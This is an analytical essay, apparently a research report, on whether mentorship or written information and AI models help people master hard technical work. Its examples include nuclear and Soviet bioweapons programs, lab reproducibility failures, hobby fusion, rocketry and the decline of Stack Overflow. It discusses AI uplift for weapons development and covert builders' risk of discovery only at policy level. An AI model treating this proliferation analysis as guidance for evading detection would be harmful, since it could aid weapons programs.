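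A program can also learn from another without any contact or documents. Many people in France thought only a superpower could build an atomic bomb until Britain tested one in 1952. Two years later, the French government committed to building its own. The French had learned from the news that a bomb was possible for a smaller power, and roughly how hard it would be to build. The Glasgow physicists had gained the same kind of knowledge from Moscow, among other things.

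MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the ability to design nuclear weapons has mostly spread without extensive personal contact between programs. Their evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than people often take from it. Know-how was essential, but each country largely re-created its own, which took years and large staffs. Countries with civilian nuclear industries or advanced conventional weapons already had some of the relevant skills. Having no mentor delayed states, but a small group has far fewer people and much less time to re-create what it lacks.

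The idea of uninvention has since broadened. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of unmaking a weapons complex, along with dismantling its institutions and changing what people think the weapons are for.

### Machines and protocols without their makers

Libya bought documents and centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In the podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, from Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the equipment was found still in its delivery crates because nobody in Libya knew how to use it. Some parts were also missing, and Libya had neither the industry nor the knowledge to make them.

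Libya's purchase of centrifuges alarmed people who assumed that a country with centrifuges could enrich uranium. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws the lesson that a technology should be assessed together with its user. But the case is ambiguous evidence about mentorship. An experienced engineer could have told the Libyans what to do with the machines, but they would still have lacked a factory to make the missing parts. Other countries developed centrifuges without much foreign help, which suggests that Libya's weak industrial base mattered at least as much as its lack of teachers.

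According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, South African scientists already understood the theory in the 1950s but did not know how to build or run a nuclear program. They gained exposure to that work in European and American laboratories, which were then eager to spread nuclear knowledge for peaceful uses.

The most direct evidence about moving a process between sites comes from the Soviet biological weapons program. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how scientists at a Russian institute designed a weapon for a plant in Kazakhstan to produce. The plant's staff received samples and extensive protocols but could not make the process work. Scientists from the institute then came to work alongside them and filled the gaps in their knowledge. Reaching production took five years, including about three years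 of experiments to adapt the process to the new plant, and the result differed from the original.

The visitors were evidently important, but they did not bring a finished solution. Most of the time went into trial and error under local conditions that the protocol's writers had not foreseen. An adviser in that position does more troubleshooting than instruction, helping the people there find out what is going wrong at a site where the adviser has never worked.

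Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists allow a rough comparison between learning with and without teachers. In the 1970s, a new Soviet facility recruited accomplished scientists from a nearby university who had never done weapons work. Experienced people from another facility trained them, and they became competent in about five years. The American scientists had started with no predecessors, and told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. The comparison suggests that teachers saved a great deal of time, but the two programs began decades apart, nobody measured competence the same way in both, and feeling that one knows enough is a vague standard.

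Even a skill learned through a long apprenticeship may not transfer to another laboratory. In the same interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory mastering one demanding technique, then could not repeat it at home. The scientists suspected a difference in the water. If they were right, the researcher had the skill but still needed someone to work out what had changed.

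### Whether contact was the cause

Groups that get help from experienced people tend to have other advantages. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* opens with a partial list of what a country needs to build nuclear weapons, including money, specialists in several fields, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A government that can attract foreign experts probably has some of these already, so visits from experts may correlate with success even if they contributed little to it.

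Money and materials probably don't explain the laser results, because the equipment was cheap and most laboratories already owned it, but ability might. Nearly every laboratory told Collins that it preferred to share information with people who had something to offer in return, so the best-connected laboratories may also have been the most capable. Some connections seem to have owed more to chance than to skill, however. One laboratory got its introduction because a member had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. Collins did not compare how often well-connected and isolated laboratories succeeded, so his study shows that contact accompanied success but does not measure how much it added.

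Checkhov brought materials to Glasgow, including fine silk thread and, on the successful visit, a new crystal. The crystal cannot fully explain the success, because the group got a similar result with American-grown sapphire. Practice is harder to rule out, since by June 1999 the Glasgow physicists had been trying for at least a year. The effect of motivation is even harder to separate from that of the visits, because Collins thinks the visits worked partly by making the group redouble its efforts. If so, contact with Checkhov contributed to the success by building confidence as well as skill, and a convincing video of the measurement might have had some of the same effect.

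The Soviet transfer controls best for these other advantages. Both sites belonged to the same state program, and the plant in Kazakhstan had samples and instructions before the visiting team came. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits the team's arrival with closing the gaps. However, the staff were also gaining experience throughout, and there was no similar plant without visitors to compare it with.

Despite these problems, the evidence that contact speeds up difficult work is good, because the same pattern appears in settings where the rival explanations differ. The evidence that contact is necessary is much weaker, since the Australian physicists and most nuclear weapons states succeeded without it. Britain had contact but was no faster.

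### Communications technology and AI

Most of these cases date from a time when learning from someone meant traveling to see them, or at least paying for a long-distance call. Revill and Jefferson argue that newer technology has partly eroded the barrier, but also that neglecting tacit knowledge distorts people's view of the threat from biology.

The laser and sapphire studies suggest that the need for in-person contact would erode first for details that can be shown on a video call. Laser laboratories already kept in touch partly by telephone in 1971. A video call could have shown the banister rail to the laboratory struggling with its machining, or the length of Checkhov's thread to Glasgow. Remote contact would have helped the plant in Kazakhstan less, because people on site had to run years of experiments regardless of who advised them.

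Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI makes biological weapons much easier to develop. Besides objecting that novices cannot recognize bad advice, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly when they treat it as laboratory tips that a model could learn to recite. The article's definition also includes communal knowledge and practices that belong to an organization's culture and structure. A chatbot that advises one person would not supply most of this. The article also criticizes assessments for examining only a single early stage of weapons work.

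Collins's laser study gives this view some support, because its go-betweens knew the details of the laser but could not teach others to build one. However, much of what the laboratories lacked was relational knowledge, which can be written down but often isn't, and a model can draw on the written experience of many laboratories, including accounts of what went wrong.

In the Hear This Idea interview, the host asked about an automated assistant that could look at a dish and tell its user whether the cells seemed healthy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought it was not really possible to put that kind of tacit knowledge into a machine, because experienced biologists recognize cells that "look really happy" without being able to explain how. But experts' inability to explain this skill doesn't mean a machine can't learn it. An image-recognition program learns from labeled examples, so an expert only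 has to say which cells are healthy. Whether a program does this well enough to be useful has to be tested on real samples.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley leaves open the possibility that AI will matter, but in the interview criticizes the habit of treating each new technology as if it took the danger "from zero to 100" and asks instead how much a tool would help. Even ten percent, in this view, would be a lot. The article recommends finding out by observing what problems scientists meet when they use AI in their experiments and how they solve them. It accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, although they would still have to do the experiments. Trained people at the plant in Kazakhstan spent about three years on such work.

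## How failed attempts are diagnosed

People diagnose failed attempts in a loop. They notice that an attempt failed, list the possible causes, choose a test that would separate some of them from the rest, change one thing, and try again. A baker whose bread doesn't rise might suspect the yeast, the flour or a cold kitchen. Putting a little of the yeast in warm sugar water tests the yeast alone. If the baker instead buys new yeast and flour and moves the dough somewhere warmer, the next loaf may rise, but the baker won't know which change mattered.

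### What an experienced helper adds

To notice a failure, people have to know what success looks like. Flat bread is easy to spot, but many laboratory procedures end in a tube of clear liquid or a column of plausible numbers whether or not they worked. Researchers therefore run controls, samples whose correct result they already know. According to *Addressing the Engagement Blind Spot*, a tutorial for teachers in the health professions, students in laboratory sessions often follow the protocol without reasoning aloud. It recommends stopping them to ask how they would interpret an unexpected result. Students who can't answer may carry an early mistake through the later steps.

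Novices who notice a failure often can't describe it usefully, because they don't know which details matter. *Teaching troubleshooting skills to graduate students* (Partipilo, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at the University of Texas at Austin that trains students to ask about the right things. An experienced researcher presents an invented experiment that went wrong. The students may ask factual questions, such as what color a solution was or when someone bought it. They may not ask whether it had gone bad, because a real experimenter could find that out only by running another test. They then agree on a single experiment, and the researcher invents a result. After about three rounds, they must name the cause. A distant adviser also has to diagnose a failure by asking questions, but the person answering may be a novice who didn't notice details such as the color.

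Experienced people also think of better candidate causes, often because they have made the same mistakes. In one session, the readings from a test of cell survival were far too scattered. The group discussed controls and growing conditions until someone who had run such tests suggested that the experimenter was sucking up cells along with the washing liquid. The suggestion was right, but the group still needed a well-chosen test. Their first experiment left out the washing, which introduced a new error. Their second kept the washing but did it more slowly and carefully, which solved the problem. Partipilo and colleagues held these sessions about once a month for almost two years and found that students enjoyed them, but did not measure whether anyone got better at fixing real experiments.

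Beginners may also blame themselves when the instructions are at fault. Doctoral students interviewed for *Experience of irreproducibility as a risk factor for poor mental health* recalled trusting the literature more at the start of their training. As they succeeded in other projects, they became less likely to blame themselves for a failure and more likely to question the published work. A beginner with a faulty document might therefore keep following the same bad instructions more and more carefully. A mentor who knows that everyone has trouble with that document can quickly stop this by telling the beginner.

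Exchanging parts with a working version of an experiment can show which part is causing a failure. *The risks of the replication drive*, by the cancer biologist Mina Bissell (2013), describes how researchers at the biotech company Genentech could not reproduce the structure of cell colonies grown in her laboratory, although they had worked there and knew its methods intimately. The two groups exchanged cells and gels and found that the problem was in the cells, which had come from an outside cell bank. The Genentech researchers had not discovered this despite their years of skill. A person working alone could not run this test, because they would have no working version to exchange parts with.

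Some experimenters can't correct a failed attempt because they aren't free to change the procedure. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology fixed many details in advance, down to the numbers of cells, so that nobody could steer the results. *The challenges of replication*, a commentary on the project's first five studies, notes that in several cases tumors in the control animals grew at a different pace than in the original work, and the laboratories could not redo the experiment another way. An academic laboratory would have varied the conditions until it got a clear answer. Some of the project's failures may therefore be due more to its rules than to missing know-how.

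### Two laboratories and one way of mixing

Bissell's laboratory in California and a group in Boston tried to separate breast tissue into single cells and sort the cells by type. They used the same tissue and what they thought was the same protocol, but they kept getting different results. They spent a year examining the procedure, according to David Crotty's *Reproducible Research: A Cautionary Tale* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2014). The National Academy of Sciences' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* reports that they found the cause when researchers from both laboratories did the experiment side by side and saw that one group stirred the cells gently while the other shook them vigorously. Both methods are common, so neither group had thought to mention its own, and nobody had known that the difference could affect the result.

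Collins would call this mismatched salience. The groups lacked a piece of information, and a few words in the protocol were enough to prevent the problem once they had it. But no document contained those words, and experts took a year to work out what they should be. Both groups were experts and neither was mentoring the other, but they benefited from having someone with different habits in the room. Their expertise may even have slowed them down, since Crotty thinks the search took so long because mixing was such a basic step and the more complex parts of the procedure seemed more likely causes.

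Readers of The Scholarly Kitchen argued about whether all this was necessary. One, who worked on a replication project, thought an outside laboratory would have found the difference immediately by comparing protocols. Another replied that the two groups had failed to find it from their written protocols, which seems decisive. The founder of a journal of filmed methods believed video would have shown the difference. Crotty asked whether anyone would have filmed something as basic as stirring.

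The replicator's other objection is harder to dismiss. If a feature of the cells is real, several methods should detect it, so there seems little reason to spend a year on one. Another laboratory, working with mouse tissue, solved a similar problem by switching methods. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* reports that published protocols for breaking the tissue down quickly gave poor results, but a slower, gentler method worked reliably. The researchers never had to find out what was wrong with the fast protocols, though they remarked that these are hard to use without every detail from the original authors. Only people who know that another method exists can switch to it.

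The cell-sorting case also became famous because it had a neat solution. Crotty suspects that many researchers would have given up, and failures that nobody solves seldom become articles. The case shows that researchers working side by side can find a cause they couldn't find from documents, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### A simple model of diagnosis

A small calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how better instructions compare with better diagnosis. It does not estimate anyone's real chances.

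Suppose a project has *n* steps, and each has a probability *s* of holding a hidden mistake. The builder gets *k* tries at each step, and each try has a probability *d* of finding the mistake if there is one. A mistake survives one try with probability 1 − *d* and all *k* tries with probability (1 − *d*)^*k*. A step therefore ends in failure with probability *s*(1 − *d*)^*k*. The project succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is

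*P* = [1 − *s*(1 − *d*)^*k*]^*n*

The table starts with a poorly equipped builder facing ten steps and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | *s* | *d* | *k* | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Better diagnosis | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Half as many hidden mistakes | 0.15 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| A tenth as many hidden mistakes | 0.03 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.80 |
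| More patience | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.69 |

Better diagnosis helps far more here than halving the hidden mistakes, because the builder benefits from it on every try. Better instructions would have to remove about five-sixths of the mistakes to match it, and instructions that remove nine-tenths help more than better diagnosis does. The ranking also changes if the builder gets only one try per step. Halving the mistakes then gives a 0.23 chance of finishing, slightly better than the 0.20 from raising *d* to 0.5. So neither factor is the bottleneck in general. Someone who can try only once needs good instructions most, while someone with a few tries may gain more from a good diagnostician.

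In this model, a builder can make up for the lack of a mentor with patience, but the work takes longer. On average, three of the ten steps contain a mistake. Working on those three would take the patient builder about 26 tries and the builder with good diagnosis about five, for nearly the same chance of finishing. At a week per try, that is half a year compared with five weeks.

Mentors and documents can each affect both *s* and *d*. A mentor who warns the learner in advance lowers *s*, and a manual with a good list of common faults raises *d*. A group that diagnoses its failures can also write what it learned into instructions for others. *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel et al., 2019) followed five research centers that measured how cultured cells respond to drugs. Although the centers started with identical cells and drugs, their first measurements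 of sensitivity differed by up to 200-fold. The centers tracked down the causes and improved the procedure, and technicians who had never seen it before could then learn to run it successfully.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of finding the mistake, so it overstates how much repeated tries help. People who haven't thought of a cause by the third try may not think of it by the twentieth. Suppose that the builder will never find half the hidden mistakes alone, and finds the other half with probability 0.2 per try. The average is still 0.1, and three tries still give a chance of about 0.08, but twenty tries now give 0.19 instead of 0.69. The way the two laboratories mixed their cells looks like a mistake of the first kind, since neither group saw any reason to question its own habit. An outsider is most useful for finding these mistakes,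 and need not be a great expert.

Mistakes also depend on each other. When a procedure has two faults, correcting only one may make no visible difference, so the builder may wrongly conclude that the correction was useless and undo it. In the model, the builder can also check each step separately, but many real projects produce no clear signal until the end. The builder then has to work out which step failed before asking why.

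An attempt can fail even when nobody has made a mistake. The National Academy of Sciences describes three researchers who tried to find out why laboratories disagreed about compounds said to lengthen the lives of worms. One laboratory counted a worm's age from when the egg was laid and another from when it hatched, and worms lived a day longer when technicians handled them gently. Aligning the protocols took more than a year, and some variation remained because certain groups of worms could split into short-lived and long-lived ones. No adviser could have removed that variation, but one who knew about it could have told the researchers to use more worms.

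The model also does not account for wrong advice. Someone who gets a confident but wrong diagnosis from a colleague, an online forum or an AI model will use up attempts acting on it, and the suggested fix may add a new fault. Even excellent advisers sometimes have no answer. *Hidden*, a review of what research reports leave out, mentions work on insulin and appetite in which highly expert members of one laboratory could not reliably detect an effect and never found out why.

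In the model, finding a mistake also fixes it. In practice, a person may know that they draw liquid off too fast but lack the hand skill to do it more slowly. The fault may also lie in the materials, in which case knowing the cause helps only people who can get better ones. Crotty describes several laboratories that spent nearly a year discovering that collagen from a single supplier varied enough between batches to change their results.

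Finally, the formula leaves out the danger that each try poses for some builders. A failure with hazardous material can injure the person making the attempt, and militants who practice risk attracting the police. Repeated tries are therefore a much better substitute for a mentor in a university laboratory than in hiding. If each try carried a 2 percent risk of discovery, again an invented figure, the patient builder would face a total risk of about 41 percent over 26 tries, against about 10 percent over five tries for the builder with good diagnosis.

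## What amateur technical communities show

Hobbyists who build difficult things run into many of the same problems as a secret group, but they have no reason to hide them. They post photographs of failed attempts, argue in public about the causes, and keep lists of who succeeded. Outsiders can therefore often see who helped whom, which is rarely possible with militants.

### Hobby fusion

A fusor is a device that uses an electric field to drive together nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, so that some of them fuse. It uses more energy than it produces, and amateurs build fusors for the challenge and to learn. Many of them meet on fusor.net, a forum where members must use their real names. Beginners are expected to search the forum's FAQs before they post a question. Richard Hull, who in 1999 became the first amateur to achieve fusion in a fusor, keeps the forum's honors list,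 where he says he wrote 99.5 percent of the FAQs. Newcomers therefore start with the written answers of one very experienced builder, and ask people directly when those answers don't cover their question.

The forum recognizes two main milestones. Members of the Plasma Club have built a working demonstration device, which glows but does not produce fusion. Since Hull tightened the rules in 2020, applicants have had to show the equipment running and to have posted about its assembly as they built it. Members of the Neutron Club have proved that they achieved fusion by detecting the neutrons it releases. Applicants must publish pictures and full data, and any existing member may question them. The questioning protects the club from false claims and helps builders, who can see a glow for themselves but may badly misread a neutron counter.

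Few people get that far. In April 2024 the forum had 4,152 registered members, and Hull's list had about 95 entries in the Neutron Club, counting each team as one. That number of entries equals a little over 2 percent of the membership, or about 4 percent of the roughly 2,200 threads introducing new members. Neither figure is a success rate, because many people join a forum without meaning to build anything.

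Hull's post *Current list of fusioneers*, from around 2000, gives a better idea of how many builders drop out. It lists eight people who were assembling parts and five who were running a demonstration device. Of those 13, only Tom Ligon, who had also worked on a professional fusion project, appears in the Neutron Club more than 20 years later. The others may have lost interest, run out of money or succeeded without telling anyone. But they had all started work, and Hull knew them well enough to list them, so contact with experienced people does not seem to have been enough for most of them to finish.

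Some of the successful entries had much closer help. One school's demonstration device took six years and 47 students, with a particle physicist and a retired nuclear physicist as mentors. Hull credits another youth team's long run of successes to its adult advisers and regrets that there are so few groups like it. The list also includes many individuals with no named mentor, though they could turn to the forum.

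*First in fusion* (Gibson, 2026) describes how Aidan McMillan, a Dallas schoolboy, spent four years working on a fusor, beginning with physics texts in which he sometimes had to look up every word. His parents have no scientific background, but they had founded a workshop for teenagers, where adults who knew about electrical hazards supervised him. When he thought the device was producing neutrons, his mother wrote to Los Alamos asking whether anyone could check. Robert Dwyer, a researcher there, had built a fusor as a teenager with help from Carl Willis, who now teaches nuclear engineering. Willis traveled to Dallas with a detector and confirmed the result while Dwyer watched remotely.

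Mentoring thus links all three builders, and Willis told Gibson that expert mentors had been essential to his development. In McMillan's case, though, the two experts got involved at the end, when they checked his safety precautions and told him that he had succeeded. He had already made most of his progress through reading, practice and help from less specialized adults, over four years that few people would have the patience for. His parents also bought the parts and gave him a place to work, so his success can't be credited to any single kind of help.

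### The student who used Claude

In August 2024 Hudhayfa Nazoordeen, a 20-year-old mathematics student, announced that he had built a fusor in his bedroom in a couple of weeks with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In a post that TechSpot reproduces, he said he had "zero hardware experience". People often cite the case as proof that AI can stand in for a teacher.

The fuller account in Core Memory's *A Young Man Used AI to Build A Nuclear Fusor* includes a lot of human help. After a friend told him about fusor.net, Nazoordeen contacted dozens of people who had tried to build a fusor. They sent him advice and warnings, including that the device could kill him. He put these e-mails, along with parts lists, diagrams and sections of books, into a collection of files for Claude to consult, so Claude's answers were based partly on what experienced builders had just told him. TechSpot reports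 that engineers on his campus also helped.

He also had some experience with tools. He had built greenhouses as a teenager and, shortly before the project, helped build experimental housing. He told Core Memory that everything he learned there "ended up being directly used with the fusor".

It is less certain than the headlines suggest that Nazoordeen achieved fusion. Core Memory's reporter saw his first device produce light and noise, but McMillan, who had to wait for a neutron detector, points out that the glow does not show that a fusor works. Nazoordeen later tried to prove fusion during a 36-hour livestream of another attempt. Zafar reports in *Man Allegedly Achieves Nuclear Fusion At Home In $3,000* that two friends worked on it with Nazoordeen, and that he used Claude for debugging, safety and instructions he could not otherwise follow. An OpenAI model helped with the wiring. Neither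 account of his work mentions an examination like the Neutron Club's.

More than a dozen people on Hull's list achieved fusion while still at school, most of them years before chatbots existed. A student with a good forum and willing friends could evidently do this without AI, so Nazoordeen's case can show at most that AI made it faster. It may well have, since he spent weeks on a project that often takes years and seems to have used the model for the back-and-forth that a patient helper provides. But he is one energetic person whom reporters noticed because his device lit up, and nobody knows how many others asked a chatbot about fusors that summer and made no progress. The models he used are also more than two years old, so his difficulties are a poor guide to what a builder would face today.

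### High-power rocketry

A mentor is optional in hobby fusion, but in high-power rocketry, which uses much more powerful motors than toy rockets, the hobby's own organizations require one for the top certification level. Fliers in the United States earn certification in three levels, mostly through the National Association of Rocketry or the Tripoli Rocketry Association.

Candidates for Level 2 in the National Association of Rocketry have to pass an online exam on regulations and basic technical knowledge before they attempt a certification flight. Level 3 also requires supervision by experienced people. Under the Tripoli Rocketry Association's *Level 3 Certification*, each candidate chooses two members of a technical advisory panel, and both must approve a detailed design before the candidate starts to build. They also advise the candidate throughout and decide at the end whether the candidate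 has passed. Panel members must have built and flown rockets of this class, according to the association's page on the panel. The association also expects mentors of student teams to have experience at the level their team is flying. Similarly, Collins found that every laboratory that taught another to build the laser had a working one of its own.

Rocketry hobbyists thus take an exam to test their written knowledge and fly a rocket to test their practical skill, and those with the most demanding projects also have an adviser. Advisers see the design before construction, when mistakes are still easy to correct. In the previous section's model, they mainly reduce the number of hidden mistakes, because builders of large rockets get few tries.

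In one count of paid-up Tripoli members, 1,062 of about 4,100, or roughly a quarter, held Level 3, compared with the 2 percent of fusor.net members who are in the Neutron Club. Mentors should not be credited with this difference, because people who pay annual dues to a rocketry club mostly intend to fly rockets, and those who lost interest have dropped off the list, while registering on a forum takes only a minute.

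Rocketry can't show that a mentor is necessary either. Everyone who reaches Level 3 must have an adviser, so there are no certified fliers without one to compare them with. The organizations also require advisers with safety in mind, since a person who could build a working rocket alone might still build a dangerous one. Even a successful flight is limited evidence of safety, and the National Association of Rocketry's *Level 3 HPR Certification* warns that one demonstration of skill "does not guarantee consistent safe performance".

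### Community biology and iGEM

Biology also has amateurs, some of whom work in community laboratories open to the public and a few at home. Many more students enter iGEM, an annual contest in which teams engineer living things to do something new. Jia and colleagues use these groups to argue that basic laboratory competence is within reach of a broad public. They count 7,500 iGEM students a year, many still in high school, and mention teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. They also cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects that American institutions awarded in 2022.

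These numbers are good evidence that ordinary people can learn the work fairly quickly, but much weaker evidence that they can learn it alone. Students taking a degree have instructors, and iGEM teams usually work in a school or university laboratory with supervisors and older students. iGEM takes in thousands of beginners every year, and it may succeed because it organizes that teaching so well. The teenagers working at home are closer to the case that worries people, but we don't know how many others tried besides the few who succeeded.

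Jia and colleagues accept that mentors who can pass on expert judgment are hard to find, and they do not claim that everything can be learned without a teacher. They estimate that basic techniques take days or weeks to learn, while learning to diagnose difficult problems takes years. iGEM fits this estimate, since its students become useful in a laboratory long before they can explain a failure that nobody has written about.

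They also say that beginners do well because many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. If a procedure still works despite small mistakes, fewer attempts fail and a mentor has less to diagnose.

### Simpler methods and better files

If better documents and easier procedures were replacing teachers, the change should be visible in hobby fusion. Hull and others have spent more than 20 years writing down what they know, and builders can now buy many parts online. Yet the Neutron Club has grown slowly and steadily. NBC New York's *DIY for the Nuclear Power Enthusiast*, apparently from 2008, reports 42 members about nine years after Hull's first success. Dated admissions from 2015 to 2023 range from two to seven a year, with no clear trend.

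That is some evidence against the idea that a better archive enables large numbers of people to succeed. The evidence would be stronger if anyone knew how many were trying, because fewer people may have started in recent years and a larger share of them succeeded. Hull also complains that many younger members were only "in it to win it" and left as soon as they had qualified, which suggests that a written archive lets some people qualify quickly without joining the community that wrote it.

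Illegal drug makers and people who share designs for home-made guns have a similar problem, and they also risk arrest. Someone who asks a stranger for help may be talking to a police officer, and an arrested student may name the teacher. So they have reason either to learn as apprentices to someone they already trust, or to avoid people and look for an easier method or a better design file. A clearer written description still depends on the reader's skill, but a design file depends on it less because the machine does some of the skilled work, much as Collins imagined a robot riding a bicycle by formula. The machine's owner still has to notice that a part has come out badly and work out why. Arrests and seizures are a poor guide to how often either route succeeds, just as court files are for militants.

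Forums also turn interactive troubleshooting into text that anyone can search. In an old thread, a beginner describes a failure but leaves out something important, an experienced member asks about it, and the first guess fails but the second works. Such archives must contain much of what Collins called mismatched salience, because a helper's question puts into writing the detail the beginner had not thought to mention.

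Someone who reads the thread later gets less from it than someone who took part. Readers have to recognize their own problem in someone else's description, often without knowing which terms to search for, and they can't ask a member who left ten years ago a follow-up question. A chatbot removes some of these difficulties because it can match a vague description to a known fault and ask for the missing detail. It learned to do this partly from the archives. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of early open models used posts from the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites as a core part of their training data, and that OpenAI made a formal agreement with the network's largest site in 2024.

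Information and mentorship therefore overlap. Some of the information online is a record of past mentorship, and an AI model trained on it can pass on a diagnosis that one person once made for another. Experimenters who want to separate the two have to decide whether reading a forum counts as having help. The 2025 trial with laboratory novices allowed participants to read forums but not to post.

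### From asking people to asking AI

Programmers have provided the clearest evidence that people will replace a human helper with an AI model when they can. For years they took their problems to Stack Overflow, a site where volunteers answer programming questions from anyone. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares how activity changed there and on four similar sites after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Two of the four were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available, and two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all five sites equally.

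Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to comparison sites. Beginners and experts both posted less, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the decline was not limited to low-quality questions. Posting fell more for the most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training data.

That early result now looks modest. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) uses the site's own database to count new questions.

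| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The decline began well before ChatGPT. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg warns against blaming AI for all of it and points to a strike by the site's moderators in 2023. Many newcomers had also found the site unfriendly. But the number of questions fell by 39 percent in the six years to 2022 and by 92 percent in the three years after. Old complaints about moderation don't explain such a sharp change. AI probably started the steeper decline, which may then have reinforced itself as the volunteers who answered questions left too.

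Easy questions were the first to decline. Han and colleagues had an AI model grade a sample of Python questions by difficulty. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7 percent, while advanced ones rose from 15 percent to 54 percent. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, researcher Neha Sharma concludes from a similar pattern that people are left with the problems nobody has solved before.

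If the Python shares held for the whole site, programmers asked about 200,000 advanced questions in 2022 and about 59,000 in 2025. This rough calculation suggests that advanced questions fell by about 70 percent and became a larger share only because easier ones fell further. Some of the missing advanced questions may have gone unanswered, since experts also leave when a chatbot satisfies most users, even though the other users still need them.

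*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) examines a smaller site that doesn't fit the pattern, a forum for programmers who work with the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, but the kinds of question that had been harder to get answered did not become a larger share of the total. The cryptocurrency market had also slumped, and an earlier slump had cut questions by 64 percent without chatbots playing a part.

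The most serious objection comes from *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), which compares 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on matters such as law, money and computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities. After ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5 percent relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. Ibrahim and Zaki then ran the same analysis on 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because posting trends in the two groups were already diverging.

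Their warning applies to any estimate based on the first few months, including the 25 percent, but it can't plausibly explain why Stack Overflow has since lost nearly all its new questions. Their main comparison also ends in May 2023, when many people had not yet tried a chatbot. The two sites may also differ because programmers can run a suggested fix and see at once whether it works, while someone with a legal problem may want to hear from a person who has been through it.

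AI has replaced asking people questions more than it has replaced reading. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) surveyed almost 900 users and found that 64 percent used AI to learn, up from 37 percent in 2024, but only 1 percent used it alone. Half used both AI and Stack Overflow. In the company's 2025 survey, three quarters said they would still ask a person when they did not trust AI's answer, even if AI could do most coding. Respondents to a Stack Overflow survey are likely to be fonder of the site than other programmers, so these figures probably overstate how often people check AI's answers elsewhere.

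Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed users who had mostly asked questions before ChatGPT's release. In the year after it, these users asked fewer questions and answered more, and their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's. Askers accepted a smaller share of their answers than before. ChatGPT seems to have met some of these users' need for help without making them good at helping others.

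Programming is an easy case for an AI adviser because a programmer can paste in the exact error message and try again within seconds at almost no cost. Nazoordeen had to hunt for tiny air leaks without any error message to locate them, which he called "by far the most annoying part" of his project. How far the shift among programmers will extend to physical work depends on how well a model can diagnose a failure from what a builder notices and reports.

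The shift also affects later learners. As Kim and colleagues point out, a private conversation with a chatbot leaves nothing for others to search. The exchange stays with the user and the company that runs the model, whereas thousands of people could find a solution posted on Stack Overflow.

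## Builders who succeeded without teachers

The gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium for power stations or weapons, seems to have spread without much personal teaching. If difficult skills could only pass from person to person, countries without access to experienced people would rarely master them. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), by R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who once advised the US State Department, examined how twenty countries developed the centrifuge. The research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, which counts 21 programs.

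### National centrifuge programs

Kemp gives most of the figures in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 volume edited by Henry Sokolski. Without foreign help, 14 of the 20 countries developed centrifuges good enough for weapons work. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, puts the number at 13 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* and adds that several others could have done it alone.

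Teams of 10 to 20 engineers built prototype centrifuges in a year or two, and the average program needed 25 months to get a basic design ready for mass production. The American and British teams that started in 1960 knew almost nothing about centrifuges at first and never had more than 15 technical staff, but they finished in about 15 months. Australia's program was the slowest independent one, taking almost six years. It started with three people and never had more than six.

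Australia probably progressed slowly more because its staff was tiny than because it lacked teachers. Its three to six people worked for six years, which is 18 to 36 person-years, while fifteen people working for 15 months is about 19. The comparison is rough because Kemp timed the Australians until they had a set of machines working together and the others until they had a design ready to produce.

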